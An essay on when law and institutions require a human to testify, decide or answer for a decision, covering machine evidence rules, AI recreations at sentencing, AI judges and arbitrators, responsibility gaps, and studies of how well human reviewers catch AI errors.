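Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that when jurors must trust a machine's claim, they face risks much like those of trusting a person. A programmer may have built in a bad assumption, or an operator may have typed in the wrong data. Neither an oath nor watching the machine work can fix these problems. Roth would instead give the opposing party access to the software before trial, to try different inputs and look for inconsistent results. She would sometimes also let that party question the people who built the system.

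A 2016 murder trial in New York showed the value of comparing results. Two programs analysed the same DNA from under a dead boy's fingernail. One gave an inconclusive result, while the other linked the DNA to the defendant, Oral Hillary. The judge excluded the second result and later acquitted him. Neither program looked unreliable by itself, and the problem emerged only because both were used.

The federal evidence committee proposed a narrower remedy, Rule 707. Judges must already check that an expert's opinion rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Furman's report raises the concern that a party could avoid this check by offering a machine's output without an expert, for example through a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. The proposed rule would apply the same standards to that output.

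The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some critics thought there was no problem yet to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence, especially in criminal cases. Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert to explain it.

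The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require that expert, but in exceptional circumstances would let a judge accept other proof in place of the expert, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The committee was still concerned about "the inability to cross-examine" and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right.

The inability to cross-examine machines may be exaggerated. Nobody can cross-examine a breathalyser, but a lawyer can ask a language model why it classified a signature as forged. The explanation may not describe what led to the answer, but that is also true of some human experts. The lawyer can also change one detail and ask the model again a hundred times without it remembering the earlier attempts, whereas a human expert would remember the earlier questions and defend the earlier answers.

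In May 2026 the committee decided to study proposed Rule 707 further instead of sending it out for another round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium to ask whether the rule was needed at all, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI project. Until the committee decides, judges have to stretch older rules to cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness.

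The committee has also held back a draft rule on deepfakes, which are convincing recordings faked with AI. Only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with a challenge to evidence on this ground, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Under the draft, a party with some evidence of fakery could make the other side prove that a recording was probably genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognised the speaker would not ordinarily be enough, because a fake can fool somebody who knows the speaker well, though it is less likely to fool somebody who was in the room when the conversation supposedly took place. If fakes become common, courts may need witnesses like Ruth more than they have since drivers began to install dashcams.

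### A voice from the smart glasses

In early 2026 Laimonas Jakštys, a businessman in a dispute over who owned a property company, gave evidence at the High Court in London through a Lithuanian interpreter. The Law Gazette reports that the judge, Raquel Agnello, noticed long pauses before his answers. He was wearing smart glasses, and she ordered him to take them off. Irish Legal News' *English judge rebukes claimant ‘coached through smart glasses’* quotes her as saying that his phone then "started broadcasting out loud with the voice of someone talking".

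Jakštys denied being helped and, according to Legal Futures' *High Court*, claimed he had been calling a taxi driver. The judge disbelieved him, found that other people had drafted his written statement, and rejected all his evidence. Bushell and Lattimer (2026), in *Witness coaching when tech meets testimony*, treat the case as a reminder of the English ban on coaching witnesses. American lawyers have more freedom to rehearse witnesses before trial, but they may not feed them answers on the stand either.

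The objection to a witness who repeats someone else's answers is much stronger than the objection to a lawyer who reads out a chatbot's. A court can judge a lawyer's arguments whoever thought of them, but it wants Jakštys's answers as evidence of what he knows. When he repeats a stranger's words, the court hears a hidden witness who has taken no oath and may have seen nothing. Replacing the stranger with an extremely accurate AI system would not help. If the system had useful information about the company, Jakštys's side should have offered that information as evidence so that the other side could test it.

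Witnesses can still have help. Jakštys was entitled to his interpreter, and an AI interpreter that translated equally well would leave his evidence just as much his own. US federal courts also let a witness look at notes to refresh her memory, and the other side can usually then inspect the notes and ask about them. The same rules would presumably let Ruth consult an AI transcript of what she said into her phone after the crash. She would have to disclose that she was using it, and then testify to what she remembered.

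### A dead man's forgiveness

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing in May 2025, and that the court then watched a video in which an AI recreation of him spoke words written by his sister, Stacey Wales. The recreation said that it was made with AI, told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said that it believed in forgiveness.

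The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and felt that the forgiveness was genuine. He then imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter, when prosecutors had asked for nine, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on an unreliable video. It is hard to tell whether the video lengthened or shortened the sentence, since he gave more than the prosecution wanted after hearing a plea for forgiveness. The appeal judges admitted that they did not know exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it had played a part.

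The court objected that the video presented the "imaginings of the victim's sister" as Pelkey's own thoughts, which it said "erases the interpretive distance" between the two. The label at the start made no difference. The court could not object to the lack of an oath or cross-examination, because Arizona requires neither when victims' relatives speak at sentencing. Pelkey had never said what the figure in the video said, whereas Dewald's generated advocate had at least delivered Dewald's own arguments.

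The court didn't object to the sentiment either. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that it accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video. Wales now plans to read the words herself at the new hearing. When she says that her brother would have forgiven the man who shot him, she is reporting her own belief, and the judge can consider how well she knew him. Even an AI system that predicted his views better than she can would only be forecasting them, and Pelkey can't correct the forecast.

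### What only the witness can supply

Personal knowledge is the part of testimony that comes closest to a constitutive requirement. If Ruth's brother describes the crash, he may be accurate, but he is giving an account of her account. The oath, cross-examination and the jury's gaze are mostly ways to check what she says, and something that checked it better could replace them. (Whether a defendant is owed a meeting with his accuser for its own sake is a separate question.)

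But personal knowledge doesn't always belong to a human. If a delivery robot was waiting at the crossing and recorded the lights, its log would be better evidence of their colour than Ruth's memory. A rule that preferred her because she is human would make the verdict less accurate. Expert opinion needs a human even less, since it doesn't depend on having seen the event. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. The other side could attack the report, but nobody had to ask what he had seen. A machine shown to be equally expert could give that kind of opinion, provided the other side had a fair chance to test it.

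A person is harder to replace when the court needs to know what that person felt, believed or meant. In a fraud trial, the jury may have to decide whether a buyer believed a salesman's promise. A system that had read all her emails might estimate a 90% chance that she did. The jury could use that estimate, and might sensibly trust it more than her testimony, since she has money at stake. But the system would be inferring her belief from her emails, while she can say what she thought when she signed the contract and explain the email in which she called the salesman a liar.

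## Must the person who decides a case be human, and hear it?

The rules that bring a witness like Ruth to court are based on the assumption that whoever decides the case will hear her. But government departments also decide disputes, and the official who signs the decision may never have met the witnesses.

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The law required him to give them a full hearing first. The agents brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew of it only from talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the US Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if the allegations were true.

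Hughes did not require the Secretary to attend the hearing. An examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift it, as long as the Secretary considered it himself before deciding. The Court did not decide whether he could delegate the whole job to an assistant, but if he did, the assistant would have to make the order as well as conduct the hearing. So the rule was less about rank than about having the same person weigh the evidence and decide the case.

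The duty to consider the evidence proved hard to enforce. When the case went back, the Secretary testified that he had "dipped into" the bulky record to get its drift, and had read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the argument at home. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down the order for a different reason, that the agents had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims. Later a lower court let the agents question the Secretary about how thoroughly he had studied the record for a new order. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), its fourth ruling in the eleven-year dispute, the Court held that such questioning was improper. The duty survived, but the people it protects can seldom find out whether anyone performed it.

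Courts face a similar problem when a judge falls ill during a trial. Under Rule 63 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, another judge may take over after certifying familiarity with the record. If there is no jury, a party can require the new judge to recall a witness whose evidence is important and disputed, unless that would be too burdensome. The new judge can rely on the transcript for the rest. People are bad at judging honesty from a witness's manner, so the best reason to recall a witness is to let the new judge ask questions. An AI system that questioned witnesses well could do that too.

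### When a minister must decide in person

English law often lets officials decide for the person who holds the power. During the Second World War, a civil servant used his minister's power to requisition a food company's factory. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal replied that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally. The official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

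The *Carltona* principle has limits. In 1973 the British government detained Gerry Adams, later the president of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. He tried to escape twice and was convicted both times. A junior minister had signed the detention order, and it emerged decades later that the Secretary of State had not considered the case himself. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions because Adams had never been in lawful custody. The legislation let the Secretary of State make such an order but allowed junior ministers to sign it, and the court inferred that only he could make it. Lord Kerr also stressed how serious it is to lock someone up without trial and saw no evidence that considering each case would have overburdened the Secretary of State.

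In both cases, the courts looked at what was at stake, how many such decisions there were, and whom the legislation named. A rarely used power over someone's liberty is therefore more likely to require the minister to decide personally than a power to requisition buildings all over the country. Neither ruling depended on who would decide better, although the civil servant probably knew more about factories than his minister did, and the junior minister may have been an excellent judge of suspects.

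Parliament has sometimes extended the idea behind *Carltona* to machines. Under the Social Security Act 1998, an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" can make benefits decisions for the Secretary of State.

In 2018 an Australian court ruled on whether a computer-generated letter could contain a decision. A tax officer had typed some details into a template, and the system produced a letter telling a man named Pintarich that about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then said it had never decided to waive the rest of the interest. Two of the three judges agreed, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a conclusion. The dissenting judge thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

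The majority reasoned that a human mind is part of what a decision is. But that doesn't explain why Pintarich should have wanted a human mind involved. The requirement protected the department that had sent the letter, at the expense of Pintarich, who had relied on it.

### Rules on automated decisions

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are large, so the article reserves few decisions to humans outright. A national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards, and companies can make them if a contract requires it or the person explicitly agrees. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

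Because the right covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could have easily avoided it by adding a human who approves everything, but European regulators insist that the human involvement be meaningful. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily, even if the lender makes the final decision.

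The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. It treats similar systems for settling disputes out of court the same way. Under its preamble, which is not binding by itself, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The duties for high-risk systems include human oversight, but they do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the courts and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

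Rules on judges' use of AI vary in strictness between countries. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, forbade its district judges to use AI to reach findings or decide what order to make. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports that the Irish Judicial Council cautions judges against relying on AI for legal analysis. American federal courts are more permissive. Interim guidance from July 2025 allows experiments with AI, and the courts' administrative office says that judges are accountable for all the work they do with it, according to *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

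Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas is one of those experimenting with AI. After releasing a 130-page ruling, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public documents in the case. He thinks such tools could have given the parties a checked answer in two months instead of ten. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed one of his election cases. Judge Edith Jones mentioned an interview in which he had described using AI, though she was not sure he had used it in that case. She warned that the public must not perceive "that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*).

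### AI judges against real ones

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have twice given language models the same case materials that other researchers had given to American federal judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal that 31 judges had decided, based on a real war crimes prosecution. Some versions described the defendant as remorseful and others as defiant, which should have made no legal difference. The precedent supported the conviction in half the versions and undermined it in the rest.

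OpenAI's GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. When the defendant was remorseful but the precedent supported his conviction, it upheld the conviction every time, while 40% of the judges upheld it. Law students in an earlier study decided much as GPT-4o did.

The second experiment used a more ordinary case. A woman had been badly injured in a friend's car, and her damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the outcome depended on which state's law applied. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Judges in South Dakota had to choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both friends lived. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran report that the 61 judges followed the law 52% of the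 time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, and so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Two weaker models followed it 50% of the time.

The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also doubt that all of their departures were mistakes, because the South Dakota test lets a court weigh other connections, such as where the accident happened. An average of the four versions set in each state puts the judges at about 77% in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. So much of the gap comes from cases in which the "correct" answer is debatable. But even under Wyoming's plain rule, the judges went wrong roughly one time in four. (Each version had only about eight judges, so these averages are rough.)

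The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suspect that some of them thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Under the view lawyers call legal realism, a good judge sometimes bends a rule to avoid a bad result, and a machine that never does so is worse. But most of the judges' opinions did not mention the effect of the cap. This kind of flexibility is a poor reason to insist on a human, because a judge who quietly picks the other state's law gives the losing side much less to challenge on appeal than one who openly refuses to apply an unjust law. The Kansas Supreme Court acted openly in 2019, when it struck down the cap and published its reasons.

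In their first study, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and nobody thinks students would make better judges. That doesn't follow, because a student might well apply a plain rule more faithfully than a judge does and still be bad at running a trial. Their practical proposal to let AI decide low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges, is easier to accept.

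Consistency is another concern. When Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes test with the same settings, GPT-4o changed its decision in 24 of 100 runs. Human judges are inconsistent too, but a court could run an AI system on the same case many times and pass the case to a person if the results differ.

### Can an AI judge listen?

A hearing is pointless unless the argument can change the result, but a judge who sides with whoever spoke last is no better than one who won't listen. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and his colleague David Lillis used AI advocates to test where AI judges fall between these extremes. They randomly assigned advocates of different quality to each side about 24,000 times, so an AI judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy would have sided with the better advocate about half the time.

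All 20 AI judges tested favoured the stronger advocates. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time. When the best advocate faced the worst, the best won from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on which model was judging. Some effect is welcome, because a better argument ought to win more often. But at 90%, a party's choice of advocate matters far more than its case, at least in close disputes like these, where each side had a respectable argument.

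Nobody has run the same test on human judges, who may be just as easy to sway. For now, comparing models with each other is more useful than comparing them with people, because a court that wanted an AI judge could reject the models that are easiest to sway.

### Is a persuasive opinion enough?

Eugene Volokh, who reproduced Judge Rosenstengel's footnote about AI agents, argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that people should judge an AI judge by its opinions. He reasoned that a program that diagnoses illness reliably is a good diagnostician, whatever is going on inside it, and that the same applies to judging. He proposed a contest in which a program and human judges write opinions on the same cases, and experts compare them without knowing who wrote which. If the program's opinions persuade the experts at least as well as an average judge's do, he sees no reason in principle not to use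 the program.

This argument is appealing partly because judges already rely on other people's writing. Their clerks, often recent law graduates, draft many opinions, and a judge who finds a draft persuasive signs it. Volokh would have AI start by drafting opinions as clerks do. Once judges were adopting nearly all of its drafts unchanged, it would be harder to say what the judges were adding.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, defends AI judges for their predictability. He argues that textualists, who hold judges to the words of a statute, value predictability most and so cannot object to a more predictable machine. But textualists may also care about who has the right to make law, which is a common reason for holding judges to the statute.

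The weakness of Volokh's test is that a skilled writer can produce a persuasive opinion for either side. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to reason as a legal realist, it gave reasons of policy and morality for the same outcome it had reached without them, so its opinion was poor evidence of why it decided as it did. The human judges' stated reasons were no better as evidence, because the defendant's remorse influenced the judges but none mentioned it. A better contest would show the experts a strong opinion for each side and ask which result was right.

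American courts require government agencies to give their true reasons for a decision and not invent better ones afterwards. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests that tools for examining a model's internal workings could eventually enforce such a rule better than courts can enforce it against officials. Since the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, courts have seldom asked officials how they reached a decision.

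### Judging as public authority

Volokh's test treats a judgment as a piece of writing, but a judgment is also binding. A law professor might write a better opinion on Huffman's case than Judge Rosenstengel did, but nobody would have to obey it. Rosenstengel's order binds Huffman because she holds public office.

This explains why a machine can't be a judge today, but not why a legislature shouldn't allow it. Parliament gave a computer the power to decide benefit claims, and could presumably let one decide small debt claims too. So anyone arguing from public authority has to show that some powers are unsuitable for a machine even if the law grants them.

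*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability is part of what governing is, and concludes that a human must stay answerable for a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions, however good the machine's output becomes. Governments have made a similar claim about war. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

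Because this argument doesn't depend on how well the machine performs, it holds under the equal-performance assumption. But it may not require a human to make each decision. The minister in *Carltona* was answerable to Parliament for a requisition he had never considered. If that is enough for public authority, a minister or a chief judge could answer for an AI system's decisions in the same way. Otherwise, answering for a decision must somehow require making it.

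Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether a machine's ruling would be law in the full sense even if it matched a human judge's word for word. He observes that people accept a good result from surgery whoever or whatever performed it. Law may be different, because its authority may rest on humans deliberating and taking part. He leaves the question open, but he describes legitimacy as people's sense that the law is fair, which leads them to trust and obey it. If so, the need for a human judge depends on public attitudes and would fade if people came to trust machines more than judges.

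The argument is stronger when the law doesn't settle the case. The equal-performance assumption needs some standard for a good answer, but in the hardest appeals, competent judges disagree about the answer even after reading everything. The court must then choose between legally defensible outcomes, and its choice binds people who had no part in the case. It matters who makes that choice, much as it matters who grants a pardon. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

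People could argue about a machine's choice too, and a legislature could vote on which system to install, just as the US Senate votes on judges who then serve for life. But a Supreme Court judge has only one vote in nine, and the next judge may decide differently. A single model could be used in every court in the country and make the same choice each time, so an appeal to another copy of it would be almost worthless. Using several different models would help if they actually disagreed. These worries are serious for a constitutional court but hardly apply to a parking fine, or to the question of which state's damages cap governs a car accident.

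### Arbitration by consent

Arbitrators get their authority from the parties' agreement rather than from public office, often through a contract signed long before any dispute arises. The parties can usually choose someone with no legal training, so the argument from public authority gives little reason to stop them from choosing a machine.

The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI arbitrator, introduced for construction disputes argued on documents alone. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the idea is to "let the AI lead", while the human's role is to "review and validate" its output. The attraction is mostly speed and price. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promotes automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap. Two builders arguing over a $20,000 invoice may sensibly prefer a quick answer from a machine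 to a better-reasoned one from a person who charges by the hour.

Some legal systems don't let the parties choose a machine alone to decide their case. French law requires arbitrators in domestic arbitration to be natural persons. Suttle reports that a Quebec court recently annulled an award that appeared to be largely drafted by AI. If the parties have chosen a particular arbitrator for her judgment, she can't hand the decision to a chatbot without their permission, any more than Pirozzi could send his colleagues to operate on Perna. That objection doesn't apply if the parties knowingly chose the chatbot.

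Arbitration still depends on the courts, because a winner whose opponent won't pay must ask one to enforce the award. American courts generally do so without checking whether the arbitrator got the law right. Someone who agrees to an AI arbitrator therefore gives up both a human decision-maker and most of the chance that a judge will correct the AI's mistakes. Two construction companies with lawyers can weigh that loss before they agree. An employee who signs a standard contract on her first day, with the arbitration clause on page 14, probably hasn't considered it. If her employer later withholds her wages, she may find that she has agreed to let an AI decide whether she gets them.

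## Does accountability require the accountable person to do the act?

If an AI arbitrator wrongly denies an employee her wages, she will want the money. She may also want someone punished, an explanation of what went wrong, and assurance that whoever runs the system will be more careful. People call all of these accountability, but each requires something different from the accountable person.

Compensation requires someone with money or insurance. Punishment, which for a professional includes losing a licence, requires someone who deserves it and has something to lose. Answerability requires someone who can give reasons and must give them when asked. Fear of these consequences should also make people careful, but that helps only if they can make the act safer.

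### Employers and ships' masters

An employer can be accountable for work that its managers don't do themselves. When a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the driver's employer normally has to pay compensation, even if it chose and trained the driver well. The employer profits from the deliveries and can usually afford to pay, while most drivers can't. It also sets the drivers' schedules, so the prospect of paying gives it a reason not to rush them.

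A ship's master is responsible for the ship at all hours but has to sleep, so other officers take turns in charge of the bridge. When the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef off Alaska in 1989, the third mate was in charge of the bridge and the master, Joseph Hazelwood, was in his cabin. Exxon paid billions of dollars in clean-up costs and compensation. A jury convicted Hazelwood of negligently discharging oil, and the Coast Guard suspended his licence for nine months, partly because he had left the bridge.

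The reason a master sometimes has to be on the bridge in person is competence, not accountability. Hazelwood was just as accountable in his cabin, but he should have been on the bridge because he might have kept the ship off the reef. That reason would weaken if a machine could navigate those waters equally well.

### The responsibility gap

In both cases, a person made the mistake. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control here means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual gives its operator that control by specifying what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for the results, and if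 it doesn't, the manufacturer is.

A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias also thinks that society won't give up such machines, because nothing simpler can do their work, so these machines will sometimes do harm that nobody controlled. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

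Matthias considers having an expert check the machine, but dismisses the idea in a footnote. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert watching it, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He dismissed the idea too quickly, because many hospitals now use AI alongside experts. But his objection becomes more convincing as the machine improves, since checking uses up the time the machine was supposed to save.

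A legislature can close part of the gap by naming who pays. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), points out that strict liability, which makes somebody pay without proof of fault, would compensate people injured by robots, and so would a public insurance fund. Matthias objects that a statistic about how often lifts perform well doesn't settle who is responsible when one fails, but an insurer can set a premium with little more than that statistic.

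Danaher thinks punishment is the real difficulty. When people are harmed, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves to be punished. Robots will cause more and more harm, but Danaher doubts that they have the beliefs and intentions that blame requires. Their makers often won't have been malicious, reckless or grossly negligent. People will therefore want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, which he calls a "retribution gap". Fining the company may not satisfy them. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many people wanted individual bankers punished.

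One could reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nothing has gone wrong when nobody receives it. Danaher agrees that this is not unjust, but worries that frustrated people will find a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

Even so, the retribution gap is a poor reason to make humans do the work. Suppose a surgeon and a robot each injure one patient in 300. Most of the injuries the surgeon causes will come from honest mistakes, and even ordinary negligence doesn't deserve retribution by Danaher's standard. In a few cases the surgeon will have been drunk or reckless, and the patient's family will have a culprit. It would be very odd to prefer surgeons to robots because of those few cases.

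People can also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Danaher discusses treating a robot company's managers like military commanders, who answer for their troops. If the rule is clear in advance, managers know their responsibility and have a reason to build in safeguards such as an off switch. As a warning, he cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although he allegedly had lost contact with them and didn't know about the crimes. He adds that severe liability could discourage the development of useful robots, and that a loose network of developers may have no one in a comparable role to a commander.

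British banking regulation has a milder version that avoids Yamashita's problem. Since 2016, banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each main area, and regulators can punish managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and in 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the outsourced work properly. He had taken a job that made him responsible for overseeing the move, though he didn't carry it out himself.

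### Blame without control

Matthias feared that there would be nobody to blame, while Madeleine Clare Elish fears that the wrong person will be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although he had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

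One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and an indirect reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much, so they turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that began the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

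In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had handed control to two pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the stall warning stopped, and the warning sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Elish observes that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

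In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went mainly to its manufacturer rather than the technicians who operated it. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians couldn't have known the machine had malfunctioned, and partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public.

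The case of Rafaela Vasquez is less clear. She was the backup driver of an Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors said Vasquez was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

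Federal investigators found that the safety driver's failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash, so she had some control and didn't use it. But they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but didn't identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking. Uber relied instead on one person staying alert while the car drove, which decades of research suggest people do badly.

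Professionals can end up in the same position. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article from an American law firm, describes a hypothetical financial adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed accounts. In a working year of 2,000 hours, she has 12 minutes for each. That is more than a robo-signer's 63 seconds, but it has to cover every trade the system makes for that client all year. If a client loses their savings, the adviser's name will be on the account, and the firm can say that a qualified person was in charge.

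### How often do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

The fairness of blaming a supervisor depends largely on whether she could have caught the error. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He found little evidence that any of these approaches works.

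Police in London, for example, thought facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges did overrule algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but often to jail people the algorithm would have released. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. A judge may have good reasons to depart from a score that leaves out relevant facts, but those reasons don't explain a racial difference. Green mentions a more encouraging result from a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

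He concludes that oversight rules can do harm because they make people comfortable with bad algorithms and shift blame from an agency's leaders to its frontline staff. He would require agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

Experiments since then have mostly tested doctors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply that contained an error.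 Three-quarters of them had judged the drafts safe.

Experts in education did somewhat better. In *EduPanel* (2026), they checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, and they wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. When there are many errors, a reviewer who catches nearly half of them is well worth having, but it would be unfair to blame her for all the ones she misses.

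Doing the act personally doesn't solve the problem if the person takes a machine's advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients. All had taken a 20-hour course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who were offered sound suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those whose suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, they lowered them by about 23 percentage points.

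Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the least experienced from 79.7% to 19.8%.

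Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to an AI model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

The experimenters planted errors in a fifth to a half of the cases, far more often than a good system would make them. Rarer errors would do less harm overall, but a reviewer who hasn't seen one for a month is probably less likely to notice the next. On the other hand, no real patient was at risk, so the doctors may have taken less care than they would at work.

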